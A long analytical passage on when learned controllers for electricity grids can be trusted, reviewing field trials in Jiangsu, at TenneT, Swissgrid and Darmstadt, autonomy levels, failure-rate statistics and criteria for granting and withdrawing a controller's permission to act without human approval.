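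Human approval protects the grid only if people reject the controller's bad proposals, and the acceptance rate doesn't show whether they do. For example, two teams might each receive 1,000 proposals, 20 of them bad, and accept 97%. The attentive team rejects 18 bad proposals and, out of caution, 12 good ones. The inattentive team rejects 30 more or less at random, about 29 good ones and one bad one.

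| Team | Accepted | Bad proposals rejected | Bad proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 97% | 18 | 2 |
| Inattentive | 97% | 1 | 19 |

Two teams can have the same acceptance rate even though one lets through almost ten times as many bad proposals as the other. A rise from 80 to 97 per cent over several months is also ambiguous, because the staff may have learned that the controller is good or may have stopped checking its proposals.

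Supervision gets harder as the controller improves, because staff see fewer unsafe set-points. If the voltage controller just meets its requirement, only about one unsafe set-point a year, out of some 105,000 proposals, gets past the runtime check to the staff. With five shift teams, each would see one about every five years, which is too rarely for anyone to stay alert.

The staff's judgement is also not fully independent of the runtime check. A control-room operator who doubts a proposal will probably test it in a simulation. If that simulation uses the same grid model as the check, an error in the model will affect both. Suppose the check misses 1 in 100 unsafe actions and the staff miss 1 in 10. If their errors were unrelated, together they would miss 1 in 1,000. If the staff missed every unsafe action that the check missed, together they would still miss 1 in 100, and staff approval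 would add no protection.

According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, GridOptions reduces over-reliance by showing evidence for and against several options instead of a single recommendation. This is plausible, since choosing between plans takes more thought than accepting or rejecting one. But the staff study at TenneT didn't test it, and a team in a hurry could still take the first plan on the list.

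The direct way to measure attention is to mix known bad proposals into sessions in the training simulator and count how many the staff reject. The numbers are small, though. If a team rejects all 20, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of

$$1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.14$$

so at 95 per cent confidence the team might still miss up to one bad proposal in seven. People are also more alert when they know they are in a test. Until a grid operator has such figures for its own staff, it shouldn't count on human approval to make up for a weak controller or a weak check.

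## What have trials with grid operators shown?

Few learned controllers have been tested outside simulation, and reports of those tests are easy to misread. Developers may call a controller "deployed" whether it only reads live measurements, advises staff, or sends commands to the equipment. "Real-world data" usually means recorded data. For each trial, it matters whether the controller's output changed how any generator or switch operated, and whether the result was measured or calculated.

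### Grid Mind in Jiangsu

The trial with the most published numbers took place in Jiangsu, a province in eastern China. It grew out of Grid Mind, the voltage controller described in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Grid Mind learned to choose voltage set-points for five generators on a simulated 14-bus grid. With random loads and one of four lines out of service, it usually corrected the voltages in fewer than two actions. The design had control-room operators verify each action before anyone carried it out.

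In November 2019, a successor was installed in the control centre of the Jiangsu grid company, a subsidiary of the State Grid Corporation of China. Every five minutes it read a snapshot from the energy management system, the software that turns raw measurements into a consistent picture of the grid. It then calculated set-points for 12 generators in five power stations. The trial covered the high-voltage grid of one city, Zhangjiagang, with 45 substations and about 100 lines.

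Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, report on 7,249 grid snapshots from 3 December 2019 to 13 January 2020. Voltages were outside their limits in 1,019 of them. The controller's set-points corrected 1,014 of these cases and improved the other five. The set-points also cut line losses by 3.64 per cent on average, so a grid that loses 10 MW in its lines would save about 0.36 MW.

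All these figures come from power-flow calculations, which the paper describes as numerical simulations in a real-time environment. It doesn't report that any generator received the set-points, so on this evidence the controller reached shadow operation. The paper also mentions a closed-loop pilot, in which a learned controller would switch capacitors and reactors to regulate voltage in a small zone, but describes it only as "underway".

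The results are also less reliable than they look. The 7,249 snapshots cover only about 60 per cent of the 12,096 five-minute intervals in six weeks, and the paper doesn't explain why the rest are missing. If the missing intervals include states for which the power-flow calculation found no solution, the test left out some of the most difficult moments. The paper also reports that 99.41 per cent of controls were "valid" without defining the word. That leaves about 43 snapshots without a valid control, and the five uncorrected voltage cases can account for only a few of them.

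The split between training and test data raises a further doubt. The researchers made two additional copies of the snapshots, shuffled them, and put 80 per cent into the training set and 20 per cent into the test set. If all three copies went into the same pool, the chance that a test snapshot had at least one identical twin in the training set was

$$1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$$

A controller could then do well on the test by remembering its training data. The paper's wording doesn't rule out a better procedure, and the results for live use may not depend on this split. But a grid operator would need to know how the data were split before accepting the test as evidence.

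The trial also had no single controller to approve, because the team ran three training processes side by side, updated them twice a week and always used the best model. Over six weeks that allows about a dozen updates, so the 99.41 per cent may be the combined result of several successive controllers. This is a sensible way to follow a changing grid, but it conflicts with the VDE process, which would require a separate test for each new model.

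### What the Jiangsu recordings add

*Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used 10,433 later snapshots from the same control centre, covering January to March 2020, in each of which the grid violated a voltage or line limit. The researchers trained controllers on 9,433 of them, tested on the other 1,000, and compared the results with those of a program that tried random set-points until it found some that worked.

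| Method | Unsolved, of 1,000 test cases | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| Random set-points | 13 | 12.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, with some randomness in its actions | 16 | 2.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, without randomness | 22 | 1 |
| Imitation learning | 21 | 1 |

The random program solved the most cases. It needed about 12 tries where the trained networks needed one, but it can test them in a power-flow program and send only the last one to the grid. If each calculation takes a second, 12 of them fit easily into a five-minute interval, so the learned controllers' extra speed is of little use to the grid operator in this task. The comparison leaves out line losses, which a random search would do nothing to reduce.

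The imitation-learning network did about as well as reinforcement learning by copying set-points that had already worked in random trials. This was possible because each case is a single snapshot, which the right set-points can repair in one step. Reinforcement learning is worth using when an action now limits the choices an hour later, as with switching. A good result on the Jiangsu task is therefore weak evidence about controllers that change the grid's layout.

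Five years later, *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes a very similar system. The paper comes from Tsinghua University, Zhejiang University's joint institute with Illinois, and the grid company of Zhejiang province. The system uses the same learning algorithm and voltage limits, and also covers line flows, but the paper still calls it a prototype. The prototype runs on a server in a provincial control centre, reads a live snapshot every five minutes, and checks its actions with a power-flow calculation before anyone implements them. The case studies use actual operating scenarios from the East China grid. Neither this prototype nor its predecessor in Jiangsu provides metered results from a generator that followed its recommendations.

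Viebahn and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning for decision support in power systems was still a research niche without substantial deployment. The Jiangsu papers are consistent with this, because a program can remain in a control centre for years without controlling any equipment.

### GridOptions at TenneT

GridOptions has progressed further into daily operations, though it is an optimiser and not a learned controller. It searches for plans for the next 24 hours that strike a good compromise between several aims, and it is designed to keep plans that differ from one another.

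A senior operator at TenneT opens the tool and chooses which forecast to use. A table shows the hours in which lines would overload if nobody acted. The operator then adds the tool's alternative plans to the table, compares how each would change the line loadings, and opens a drawing of the substation to see the switching steps. The tool cannot operate circuit breakers itself. Carrying out the plan is a separate job, which includes giving switching instructions by telephone.

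In 2024, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues presented the method in *GridOptions Tool*, together with the French software company Artelys and TU Delft. The paper reports that the tool's plans are a significant improvement on both doing nothing and the strategies operators already knew. The developers made this comparison themselves, and it covers the plans the tool generates, not how many of them the control room carried out or the results measured afterwards.

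The study with all eight users measured their experience of the tool, not its effect on the grid. Viebahn and colleagues reported favourable usability scores, but found that the group had little familiarity with AI tools and was neutral about relying on them. The operators gave the tool middling marks for integration and rated its other good points highly. The AI4REALNET project helped fund the study, but the study provides no evidence about a learned controller.

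By 2026 the tool still only gave advice. Koster and colleagues describe the flow of information as one-way, from the AI to the operator.

NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, counted 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States with partly developed or working software for optimising the grid's topology. It found evidence that basic versions supporting the control room had reduced costs by up to $100 million. This is the best sign so far that computer-generated switching advice can pay for itself, but it is weak evidence about machine learning. NESO found only a handful of operators in the early stages of using machine learning for this task, and their tools were still confined to test environments or limited control-room support.

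### The Swiss autopilot

Switzerland has the clearest case of software marketed as AI in closed-loop operation on a national grid, meaning that it acts without approval of each action. Swissgrid, the transmission operator, has to buy control energy whenever generation and consumption depart from the plan. This requires predicting how large the gap will be, then activating the right amount from the cheapest offers. The company's "Optimizer Autopilot" now does both. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, the tool determines which control energy is needed and activates it fully automatically, while operators regularly check and categorise the results.

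It isn't clear whether the Optimizer counts as a learned controller. Steiner, a communication manager at Swissgrid, calls it AI but doesn't explain how it works. It could forecast the imbalance with a trained model and then select the offers with a conventional optimiser or even a sorted list. If so, the case shows that a grid operator will let software act on a learned forecast, which is a smaller step than letting a trained policy choose the action.

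The idea for the project came from several master's theses. The first prototype only gave advice, and staff asked why a machine should do better than people with decades of experience. They hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid then brought interns into the control centre to help, and usage rose. At a joint meeting, the teams decided to give it a try, and they turned the advisory tool into the autopilot between January and May 2025.

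Advisory operation should produce evidence about whether the advice is good. A high usage rate is not evidence of that, especially when a company has assigned extra people to raise it. Swissgrid probably compared the tool's decisions with those of its staff before May 2025, but the account includes no such comparison. It also doesn't report savings, the number of wrong activations or how often staff step in.

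Activating control energy is a good first task for closed-loop control. If the software activates too much, Swissgrid pays for energy it didn't need and can correct the amount soon afterwards, but a bad topology change can overload a line within minutes. So a grid operator would not learn much about closed-loop switching even from a year of good results in the Swiss control room.

### A closed-loop test in a factory

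The most useful closed-loop test of a controller that is certainly learned took place in a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt, not on the public grid. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes the factory's heating network. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to produce heat and electricity, a boiler produces heat alone, and a storage tank lets the factory produce heat when electricity prices are favourable.

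The controller chose a new action every three minutes. It had three options for each of four devices (the two power units, the boiler and the tank), such as off and two temperature settings, which makes $3^4 = 81$ combinations. The researchers kept the number of combinations small to make live operation more stable. They also blocked any action that would have stopped a power unit less than three hours after it started. The factory's conventional rules remained as a fallback and, in production mode, took over whenever the water in the buffer tank left the range from 45 to 85 °C.

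In simulation, the learned controller was cheaper than the conventional rules. In a three-day trial on the real system, it ran stably but cost 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly 4 per cent more than the 8.3 cents for the rules. Prices and demand change from day to day, so three days are too few to settle which is better, but the trial does show that the saving in simulation did not automatically transfer to the real system.

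In a two-day check, the simulator's totals were within 6 per cent of the measured electricity and 5 per cent of the measured gas, but those errors are larger than the cost difference between the two controllers. Some of the error probably affects both controllers alike and cancels out, though a developer can't count on that. Several of the model's fitted values were also at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests that something in the model or the meters was wrong. Lademann and colleagues add that the controller received no forecasts, and that limiting its options for stability limited its possible savings.

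After the fallback rules had brought the temperature back into range, the learned controller resumed automatically. This is convenient in a factory with hot-water tanks, but it would need a closer look on a power grid. A grid controller that repeatedly drove voltages to their limit could keep causing the same problem all night, with the fallback correcting it each time. Any report of such a trial should therefore include the number of times the fallback took over.

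Evidence from a factory also applies only partly to power grids, because a heating network reacts slowly and an error leaves some water too cold. But the team tested the same controller in a simulator and on real equipment, compared it with the existing method in both, and published the unfavourable result. None of the accounts from grid operators includes all of this.

### Real data, simulated control

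A more basic obstacle in German work on local grids is that utilities often don't know what is happening on their low-voltage lines. AI4Grids, a research project that ended in December 2023, tried to control such grids with few measurements. As its leaders explain in the municipal magazine stadt + werk (2025), one model forecasts a range of possible loads at unmetered points, and another forecasts solar output. A conventional power-flow calculation combines these forecasts. A neural network then assesses the state of the grid and proposes measures such as shifting loads or reducing solar output.

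The team installed meters at ten stations in the area of the local utility Stadtwerk am See. It tested the complete system in a hardware-in-the-loop laboratory at the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems, using a simulated copy of a grid and real measurements. The project leaders conclude that the approach is practicable. They report a test accuracy of 94.4 per cent for the network at the centre of the controller, but this figure doesn't measure how the errors in the other 5.6 per cent of cases would have affected a utility's voltages.

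The utility describes the project more modestly. Jan Etzel, who runs its grid, told NS Energy that the project used data from an industrial estate to "successfully simulate grid control". The same article describes AI in distribution grids as being at an early stage. A successor project, flowgrids, is to handle field operation.

Some studies have tested learned controllers on data from real power systems without letting them run any equipment. *Control of Renewable Energy Communities using AI and Real-World Data* (2025) evaluates a controller for energy sharing on a year and a half of recordings from four households. In that test, the controller cut peak demand by 9 per cent and energy costs by nearly 5 per cent. The paper names live testing as the next phase. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does the same kind of test on a much larger scale, using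 operational data from the East China grid, with 5,686 lines and 579 generators.

ODAL, a German project with the transmission operator 50Hertz, is developing software that detects and explains unusual grid states, recommends responses, and generates difficult scenarios for training staff, according to Fraunhofer IOSB-AST's project page, *ODAL*. The partners are building these functions into 50Hertz's modular control system and testing them in real-time simulation. The software could become a good assistant, but the project offers no evidence about a trained policy that chooses control actions, because the software only advises on them.

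Grid operators have also helped to build simulators. RTE, 50Hertz and Britain's system operator took part in the *RL2Grid* benchmark. Their involvement makes its rules more realistic, but it isn't evidence that they have tried its controllers on their grids.

### How far each case has gone

| Furthest documented stage | Case | Learned controller? | Extent | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop, national grid | Swissgrid's Optimizer Autopilot | Unclear | In service since 2025; no performance figures | Swissgrid |
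| Closed loop, factory | Darmstadt heating network | Yes | Three days | Its developers |
| Advisory operation | GridOptions | No, it optimises | Eight senior operators | TenneT with university partners |
| Live data, calculated effects | Voltage control in Jiangsu | Yes | Six weeks, 7,249 snapshots | Its developers |
| Live data, calculated effects | East China prototype | Yes | A snapshot every five minutes | Its developers |
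| Hardware in the loop | AI4Grids | Yes | Laboratory tests; ten metered stations | Its developers |
| Recorded data | Zhou and colleagues | Yes | 10,433 snapshots | Its developers |
| Recorded data | East China frequency control | Yes | A grid with 579 generators | Its developers |
| Recorded data | Energy community | Yes | Four households, 18 months | Its developers |
| Real-time simulation | ODAL | No, it detects anomalies | In development | Project partners |

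On public grids, controllers known to be learned have only been tested on live data, with their effects calculated rather than measured. Two other systems went further into operation, but one is an optimiser and the makers of the other don't disclose how much of it is learned. Voltage set-points and control energy are the tasks that have come closest to the live grid, and both allow small corrections. None of these trials covered topology control by reinforcement learning.

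Companies may have done more than the table shows. The Jiangsu pilot might have run in a closed loop for years without an English-language paper, and suppliers have commercial reasons to keep their results private. But a grid operator can only rely on others' experience if it can read about it.

One reason for the gap is that grid operators are cautious. PJM, which runs the transmission system in a large part of the eastern United States, held a meeting in October 2026 on applying AI to its work. Its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." He instead listed uses such as outage planning, forecasting and training.

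### What decided the moves between stages

None of these accounts gives a measurable condition for moving from one stage to the next. The first Grid Mind paper comes closest, suggesting that people can trust a controller more, and use it online, once it performs well on many unseen cases. That is the right idea, but the paper doesn't specify how many cases or how well the controller must perform. In Jiangsu, the developers published criteria for each action: voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 times the nominal value, no overloaded lines, and a target of cutting energy losses by at least 0.5 per cent. They published no pass mark for the controller as a whole or for starting the closed-loop pilot.

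The Swissgrid project moved forward because of management attention, momentum and the wish for a higher usage rate. AI4Grids moved to its next stage when one grant ended and another began. Unlike the others, the Darmstadt test had exact temperature limits for taking control away from the software, but those limits applied from minute to minute and didn't determine whether the trial should start.

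The VDE study appeared in July 2025, after the Swiss autopilot had gone live and long after the Jiangsu trial, so those teams could not have followed its process, and no public trial has used it yet. GridOptions would be a good existing case to apply it to, because the user study explicitly presents its scores as a baseline for later versions. TenneT would have to add thresholds, deliberately bad plans, and a record of what happened on the grid after each accepted plan.

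### Failures in the record

The failures reported in these accounts are mostly small. Diao and colleagues mention five voltage problems that their controller reduced but did not eliminate. Zhou and colleagues list every unsolved case and acknowledge that a random program beat their own. Swissgrid admits that staff ignored its first version. The Darmstadt result is the only one in which a learned controller on real equipment did worse, on the measure that mattered, than the method it was meant to replace.

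No account describes a trial that a grid operator stopped because the controller was unsafe or useless, though some probably have been. If ten companies each tried a controller, seven quietly gave up, and three reported success, a reader of the three reports would conclude that such trials always work. The developers or the company using the tool measured nearly every result in the table, so nobody else was in a position to report failed trials.

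A team that abandoned a voltage controller after three months probably learned whether the cause was the training, the grid model, the data connection or the staff's refusal to use it. Because such findings go unreported, another grid operator may lose three months to the same mistake, or correct the training when the fault was in the data.

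## When may a controller act without approval, and when must it lose that permission?

Grid operators already let some equipment act without approval. *Systematisierung der Autonomiestufen in der Netzbetriebsführung* (Braun et al., 2021) distinguishes six levels of autonomy in grid operation, modelled on those for self-driving cars. The definitions below come from the VDE's open paper of the same title (2020).

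| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Staff decide and operate the equipment by remote control | Opening a breaker from the control room |
| 1, assistance | A program supplies information (1a) or proposals (1b), and staff decide | Proposals for redispatch |
| 2, partial automation | Staff start a function, which then acts without further approval | A prepared switching program |
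| 3, conditional automation | A condition that staff defined beforehand starts the function | Disconnecting customers when the frequency falls |
| 4, high automation | Automatic functions handle normal operation and common faults, and staff handle rare disturbances | None yet |
| 5, full automation | People only set the goals and rules and start the system | None yet |

Advisory operation is automation level 1b, and closed-loop operation starts at level 2. *Aktuelle Ergebnisse zur Aktualisierung der Roadmap Netzautomatisierung* (2024) reports that the VDE found nothing above level 3 in control rooms in 2020 and that a team was revising the levels by 2024.

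Some level 3 functions are drastic. Automatic load shedding, for example, can disconnect up to half of the grid's load in steps when the frequency drops. Engineers accept this because the rule is short, anyone can read it, and they can test every step. So a severe consequence doesn't by itself rule out automatic action. A learned controller at level 3 would have the same permission as load shedding, but nobody could read its rule.

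### Should people keep the final decision?

Stiasny and colleagues want qualified staff to make decisions and prefer to use AI outside closed loops. They add that much of the benefit of AI comes from preparing decisions that depend on a lot of data, which doesn't require giving up approval. They do expect that AI agents could one day make some partial decisions, with a control-room operator still answerable for the result. The open summary of the CIGRE paper by Vogt and colleagues ends with supervised online operation and doesn't include an autonomous stage.

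Others doubt that people can keep up. The energy news service E&E News reports that researchers at RTE, the American institute EPRI and partner organisations warn that grids will become too complex and fast-moving for human operators. *The Vision of Self-Management in Cognitive Organic Power Distribution Systems* (2022), from the University of Kassel, Fraunhofer IEE and the grid operator Amprion, goes furthest, arguing that only full automation can coordinate millions of devices in hundreds of thousands of local grids. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the AI4REALNET project includes three levels of automation: full human control, a level at which people and AI learn together, and "trustworthy full AI-based control".

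Some of these arguments don't show that a controller needs to act without approval. AI4REALNET (2026) points out that conventional tools can be too slow for real-time decisions such as choosing a new topology, but the slow part there is finding the action. A learned controller that finds one in a second and shows it to a control-room operator solves that problem, and the operator still approves the action.

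The strongest argument for letting a controller act without approval is what the VDE calls curative operation. Under the N-1 rule, the two parallel 100 MW lines from the beginning may carry only 100 MW between them. Curative operation could raise that to 120 MW without a new line, provided that when one line fails, something brings the other back down to 100 MW before it overheats. The grid's security then depends on an action after the fault, and the VDE concludes that this requires fast reactions and more automation.

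The time available to relieve an overloaded line depends on the size of the overload. At 120 per cent of the line's limit, staff may have a few minutes. At 160 per cent, the line produces about two and a half times as much heat as at its limit, and staff could lose the line while waiting for someone to read the controller's proposal.

Even here, people can approve the action in advance. Suppose that one evening six possible line outages would need a quick response. The controller prepares a plan for each, the runtime check tests it against the simulated outage, and a control-room operator approves all six before the peak. If one of those outages occurs, its approved plan starts at once. This fits level 3, in which staff set the condition beforehand, and it keeps the final decision with them. It works only while there are few plans and the grid stays close to the state they were made for.

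Only a fairly narrow group of tasks, then, requires a controller to choose and carry out its own action. Some come too often for individual approval, and others are both too urgent for approval and too varied to plan for. The two kinds need very different amounts of evidence.

### What a year without failures proves

Suppose a controller runs under supervision for a year, or 8,760 hours, without a failure. If hours were independent, the sample-size formula used for the offline tests would give an upper limit on the failure rate of

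$$1 - 0.05^{1/8760} \approx 0.00034$$

per hour at 95 per cent confidence, or about 3.4 in 10,000. That sounds small, but it amounts to three failures a year. A controller that causes three failures a year on average still has a 5 per cent chance of getting through a particular year without one.

For an action that could black out a city, a grid operator might ask for at most one failure in a million hours. Showing this from operation alone takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years. If one failure occurred during that time, the total time needed would rise to about 542 years.

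Counting decisions in place of hours seems to help. The invented voltage controller makes 8,640 proposals in a 30-day month, and a month without an unsafe one would appear to limit its failure rate to about 0.035 per cent. But successive grid states aren't independent. If conditions renew themselves only every six hours, the month contains 120 independent cases, and the limit becomes

$$1 - 0.05^{1/120} \approx 0.025$$

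So up to 2.5 per cent of six-hour periods, or about 36 a year, might contain an unsafe proposal. The evidence had appeared 72 times as strong as it was. Even six hours is a generous assumption, since a high-pressure area can stay over a region for a week. A month of data from June also includes no winter evenings.

Supervised operation is still useful because it tests the data connection, the staff and the grid model under real conditions. But it can't establish a very low failure rate alone, even if the grid operator counts failures carefully.

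### Getting by with fewer hours

A verified runtime check is the most useful supplement, because testers can try it on as many unsafe actions as they like. If the voltage controller makes the 105 unsafe proposals a year that its profile allows, a check that misses 1 in 10,000 would let one through about every 95 years. Demonstrating that miss rate requires the check to block 29,956 unsafe set-points without a miss, which is feasible on a computer.

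The calculation assumes that the test set-points resemble the controller's mistakes. If testers create unsafe set-points by adding 5 kV to good ones, any check will catch them. The controller's real mistakes may occur mostly in states where the grid model is wrong, and the check may miss half of those. So the testers should collect unsafe proposals from the controller, including earlier versions of it, and judge them with a different grid model.

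Many similar sites can also supply hours quickly. A thousand local substations running the same controller produce 342 years of operation in about 125 days. But they share weather and software. For a sample of $n$ sites whose results have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, a standard approximation for the number of independent sites they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

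With a correlation of only 0.01 between sites, a thousand sites provide as much evidence as about 91 independent ones, and the 125 days become nearly four years. The damage also adds up if all the sites fail on the same cold evening. This approach suits voltage control in local grids, where there are many comparable sites and a failure affects a street or two. It does not help a transmission operator, which has only one grid.

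Evidence from simulation is easy to gather before deployment but hard to weigh. Suppose a controller runs for 3 million independent simulated hours without a failure. If a simulated hour counted as much as a real one, this would support an upper limit of one failure per million hours. If it counted for a tenth as much, the limit would be one per 100,000 hours. If the simulator leaves out the cause of the failure, the simulated hours count for nothing. No formula supplies the right weight. It is sensible to test the controller in simulation and use live operation to check the simulator's accuracy, because a year of operation provides only a handful of chances to see a rare failure but over 100,000 chances to compare a predicted voltage with a measured one.

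Choosing a low-consequence task avoids the problem because it requires less evidence. If a wrong action wastes 2,000 euros of energy, three a year cost 6,000 euros, and one clean year is enough evidence for most companies. One example outside the control room is AI that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. RAND, an American research institute, modelled one very cold week in Europe and found that such systems more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 per cent. An error in one building leaves some offices cold. However, the grid operator has to consider how many copies of the controller act together, because the consequences are no longer low if ten thousand buildings all switch on at 18:00.

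The grid operator can also limit the controller's permission by region, type of action or grid state. A regional limit works well for voltage, which is mostly local, but less well for switching, which changes power flows outside the region. A limit on the type of action, such as allowing small set-point changes but no breaker operations, is easy for a computer to enforce.

If a controller may act without approval only in certain grid states, only the hours spent in those states provide live evidence of how often it fails. If those are calm states that make up 80 per cent of the year, a year without failures provides 7,008 relevant hours and puts an upper limit of 0.043 per cent per hour on the failure rate. If they are emergencies that make up 1 per cent of the year, there are about 88 relevant hours and the upper limit is 3.4 per cent per hour. Permission is therefore easiest to justify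 in calm states, where staff need it least because they have time to approve proposals, and live evidence is scarcest for emergencies that leave no time for approval.

This considerably weakens the argument from speed, which shows that automatic action would be valuable in an emergency but gives no reason to believe that a particular learned controller would act well in one. The case for acting without approval is much stronger for frequent, small corrections, because live evidence accumulates, mistakes do little harm, and staff who had to approve each correction would soon stop paying attention. For urgent actions with large effects, it is better to approve plans in advance and have a conventional program carry them out.

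### Controllers that are safe only on their own

All these methods evaluate one controller at a time. Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025) examined what happens as more participants in a grid use AI. Their working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

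According to RAND, the researchers ran thousands of simulations while raising the number of grid operators with AI. The grid performed well until "a critical mass of AI-enabled operators" began to take hold, and then its overall performance began to slip. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of options, and those without it struggled to make sense of the unexpected moves and to respond as the grid's performance swung.

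An invented example shows how this can happen even if every controller passes its own check. A line on the border between two regions carries 110 MW against a limit of 100 MW, and a parallel line with the same limit carries 75 MW. Each region's controller detects the overload and decides to move 15 MW to the parallel line.

| | First line | Parallel line |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 110 MW | 75 MW |
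| One controller acts | 95 MW | 90 MW |
| Both act | 80 MW | 105 MW |

Either action alone solves the problem, but both together overload the second line. Each runtime check was correct about its own controller but did not account for any action by the neighbour. If both controllers then react to the new overload, they may push the power back again.

The RAND result comes from a game-theoretic model, so it is a warning rather than a forecast. Tapia and colleagues found that AI could undermine efficiency when the players' choice of actions is unrestricted, enough of them use AI, and clearly inefficient decisions are possible. A narrow permission and a good runtime check help restrict the choice of actions and prevent clearly inefficient decisions. In the example, a rule that only one region may act on a border line at a time would be enough.

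A grid operator can't approve its tenth controller just because the first nine passed their tests. Ten controllers form 45 pairs, and each new one changes the conditions under which the others passed. The grid operator should simulate a new controller together with the automatic equipment already in service nearby, including conventional regulators and the controllers of neighbouring companies. RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electric system, and a register of these reports would be useful just for showing grid operators which controllers to include. If suppliers refuse to share a model with a competitor's customer, the grid operators could at least exchange limits on how far and how quickly each controller may act.

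### Criteria for acting without approval

Neither Stiasny and colleagues nor the CIGRE summary gives criteria for moving from advisory to closed-loop operation. The table is a synthesis, and its figures for the voltage controller are invented.

| Criterion (synthesis) | For the voltage controller | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|
| A written permission names the region, the actions and the grid states | One 110 kV region, set-points within 1 kV of the last approved value, no line out of service | VDE, level 3, where staff define the condition |
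| The tolerable failure rate follows from the possible damage | At most one unsafe set-point in ten years reaches the grid | The risk assessment behind the requirement profile |
| The live record covers the permitted states in every season | A year of advisory operation in which no unsafe proposal passed the runtime check | The limits from operating hours |
| The runtime check blocks the controller's own kinds of mistake | 29,956 unsafe set-points, all blocked | The sample-size formula |
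| The grid responds as the simulator predicts | Measured voltages within 0.2 kV of the predicted ones after accepted proposals | The division of labour between simulator and live grid |
| The controller works alongside other automatic equipment | A joint simulation with all regulators in and next to the region | RAND's simulations |
| The fallback is fast enough for the task | The last set-points a person approved return automatically | VDE, which always requires a fallback |
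| Conditions for withdrawal are programmed and rehearsed | An unannounced test every three months | Stiasny and colleagues on monitoring |

All eight conditions must hold. Regardless of the rest of the record, the controller should not start acting without approval if it has made an unsafe proposal that nobody can explain, or if the model, the check or the grid model has changed since the grid operator collected the evidence.

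The joint simulation is the hardest criterion to meet because it depends on other companies. Managers will most want to shorten the year of advisory operation, which would be reasonable for a task in which every error has only minor consequences. For voltage control, a year is already a compromise because it includes only one winter.

The controller should also return to advisory operation after a set period, say 12 months, unless somebody renews its permission. Without an expiry date, it is easy to put off the decision to stop using a model that no longer fits while everything seems to be working.

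### Noticing that the grid has changed

VSL, the Dutch metrology institute, found that checking software once is not enough for machine-learning models in changing environments, and proposed a framework for assessing their reliability continually.

To detect distribution shift, a grid operator needs measurements that change sooner than the count of harmful actions. If the rate of those actions rises tenfold, from one in ten years to one a year, the operator will wait a year on average for the first sign of the shift, which will itself be an accident.

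The mix of inputs can change after testing. For example, solar output might have exceeded 900 MW in 2 per cent of the test scenarios but in 9 per cent of the hours this summer. A simple range check would not detect the change, because every value is still inside the operating domain, which ends at 1,100 MW. If testers set a separate limit for sunny states, the grid operator can recalculate the overall limit for the new mix, as with the storms in the offline tests. Otherwise, the operator knows only that the old overall limit no longer applies.

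Another is the rate at which the runtime check refuses proposals. Refusals come in clusters, so an alarm that reacts to one bad day would go off in every storm. A standard method from quality control, the cumulative sum, adds up the excess over several days:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of refusals on day $t$, and $k$ is set somewhat above the usual daily number. Suppose the check normally refuses about 3 of the 288 daily proposals, $k$ is 5, and the alarm goes off when $S$ exceeds 15. A stormy day with 18 refusals raises $S$ from 0 to 13, and $S$ then falls by 2 on each normal day. If the refusal rate instead rises to 4 per cent, about 12 a day, $S$ goes to 7, 14 and then 21, and the alarm goes off on the third day.

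The choice of $k$ and the alarm level is a trade-off between false alarms and late detection. People soon ignore an alarm that is too sensitive. Stiasny and colleagues describe the same difficulty in software that detects cyberattacks, where false alarms are a particular problem after changes to the process or its configuration. The grid operator should therefore test the alarm on past data, including maintenance periods, before relying on it.

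Closed-loop operation also removes an early warning. In advisory operation, staff still make their own decisions, so they can notice if they increasingly disagree with the controller. Once the controller acts alone, staff make few decisions to compare with its own. Returning the controller to advisory operation for one week every three months would restore the comparison and give staff some practice.

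### Withdrawing the permission

Many reasons for withdrawing permission are known long in advance. For example, the grid operator knows about a new transmission line years before it goes into service, so it can schedule new tests early. Reasons that only show up in the measurements are harder to handle.

After a change, the controller should go back to the earliest stage whose results no longer apply.

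| Trigger | What it undermines | Re-entry |
|---|---|---|
| New line or substation | Tests on the old layout | Offline tests, finished before the line is in service |
| New solar park or power station | The operating domain and the mix of test scenarios | Requirement profile |
| New voltage limit or market rule | The requirement itself | Requirement profile |
| New meters or data format | Evidence about live data | Shadow operation |
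| A neighbour starts an automatic controller | The joint simulation | Advisory operation until a new one succeeds |
| Refusals exceed the alarm level | Unclear until somebody finds the cause | Advisory operation at once, then wherever the cause points |
| An unsafe action reaches the grid | Possibly everything | Fallback at once, then the requirement profile |

Staff should be able to withdraw a controller's permission to act without approval before they can prove that something is wrong, because a blackout may happen before they have proof. If the trigger turns out to be harmless, the withdrawal causes some inconvenience. For example, if a burst of refusals came from one faulty meter, the controller can regain its permission after the repair and a short period of shadow operation.

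When a controller loses permission to act without approval, a fallback must take over. The VDE names three kinds: a safe operating state, a second automatic system, and trained staff acting by hand. Staff can't be the fallback if the grid operator let the controller act alone because people were too slow.

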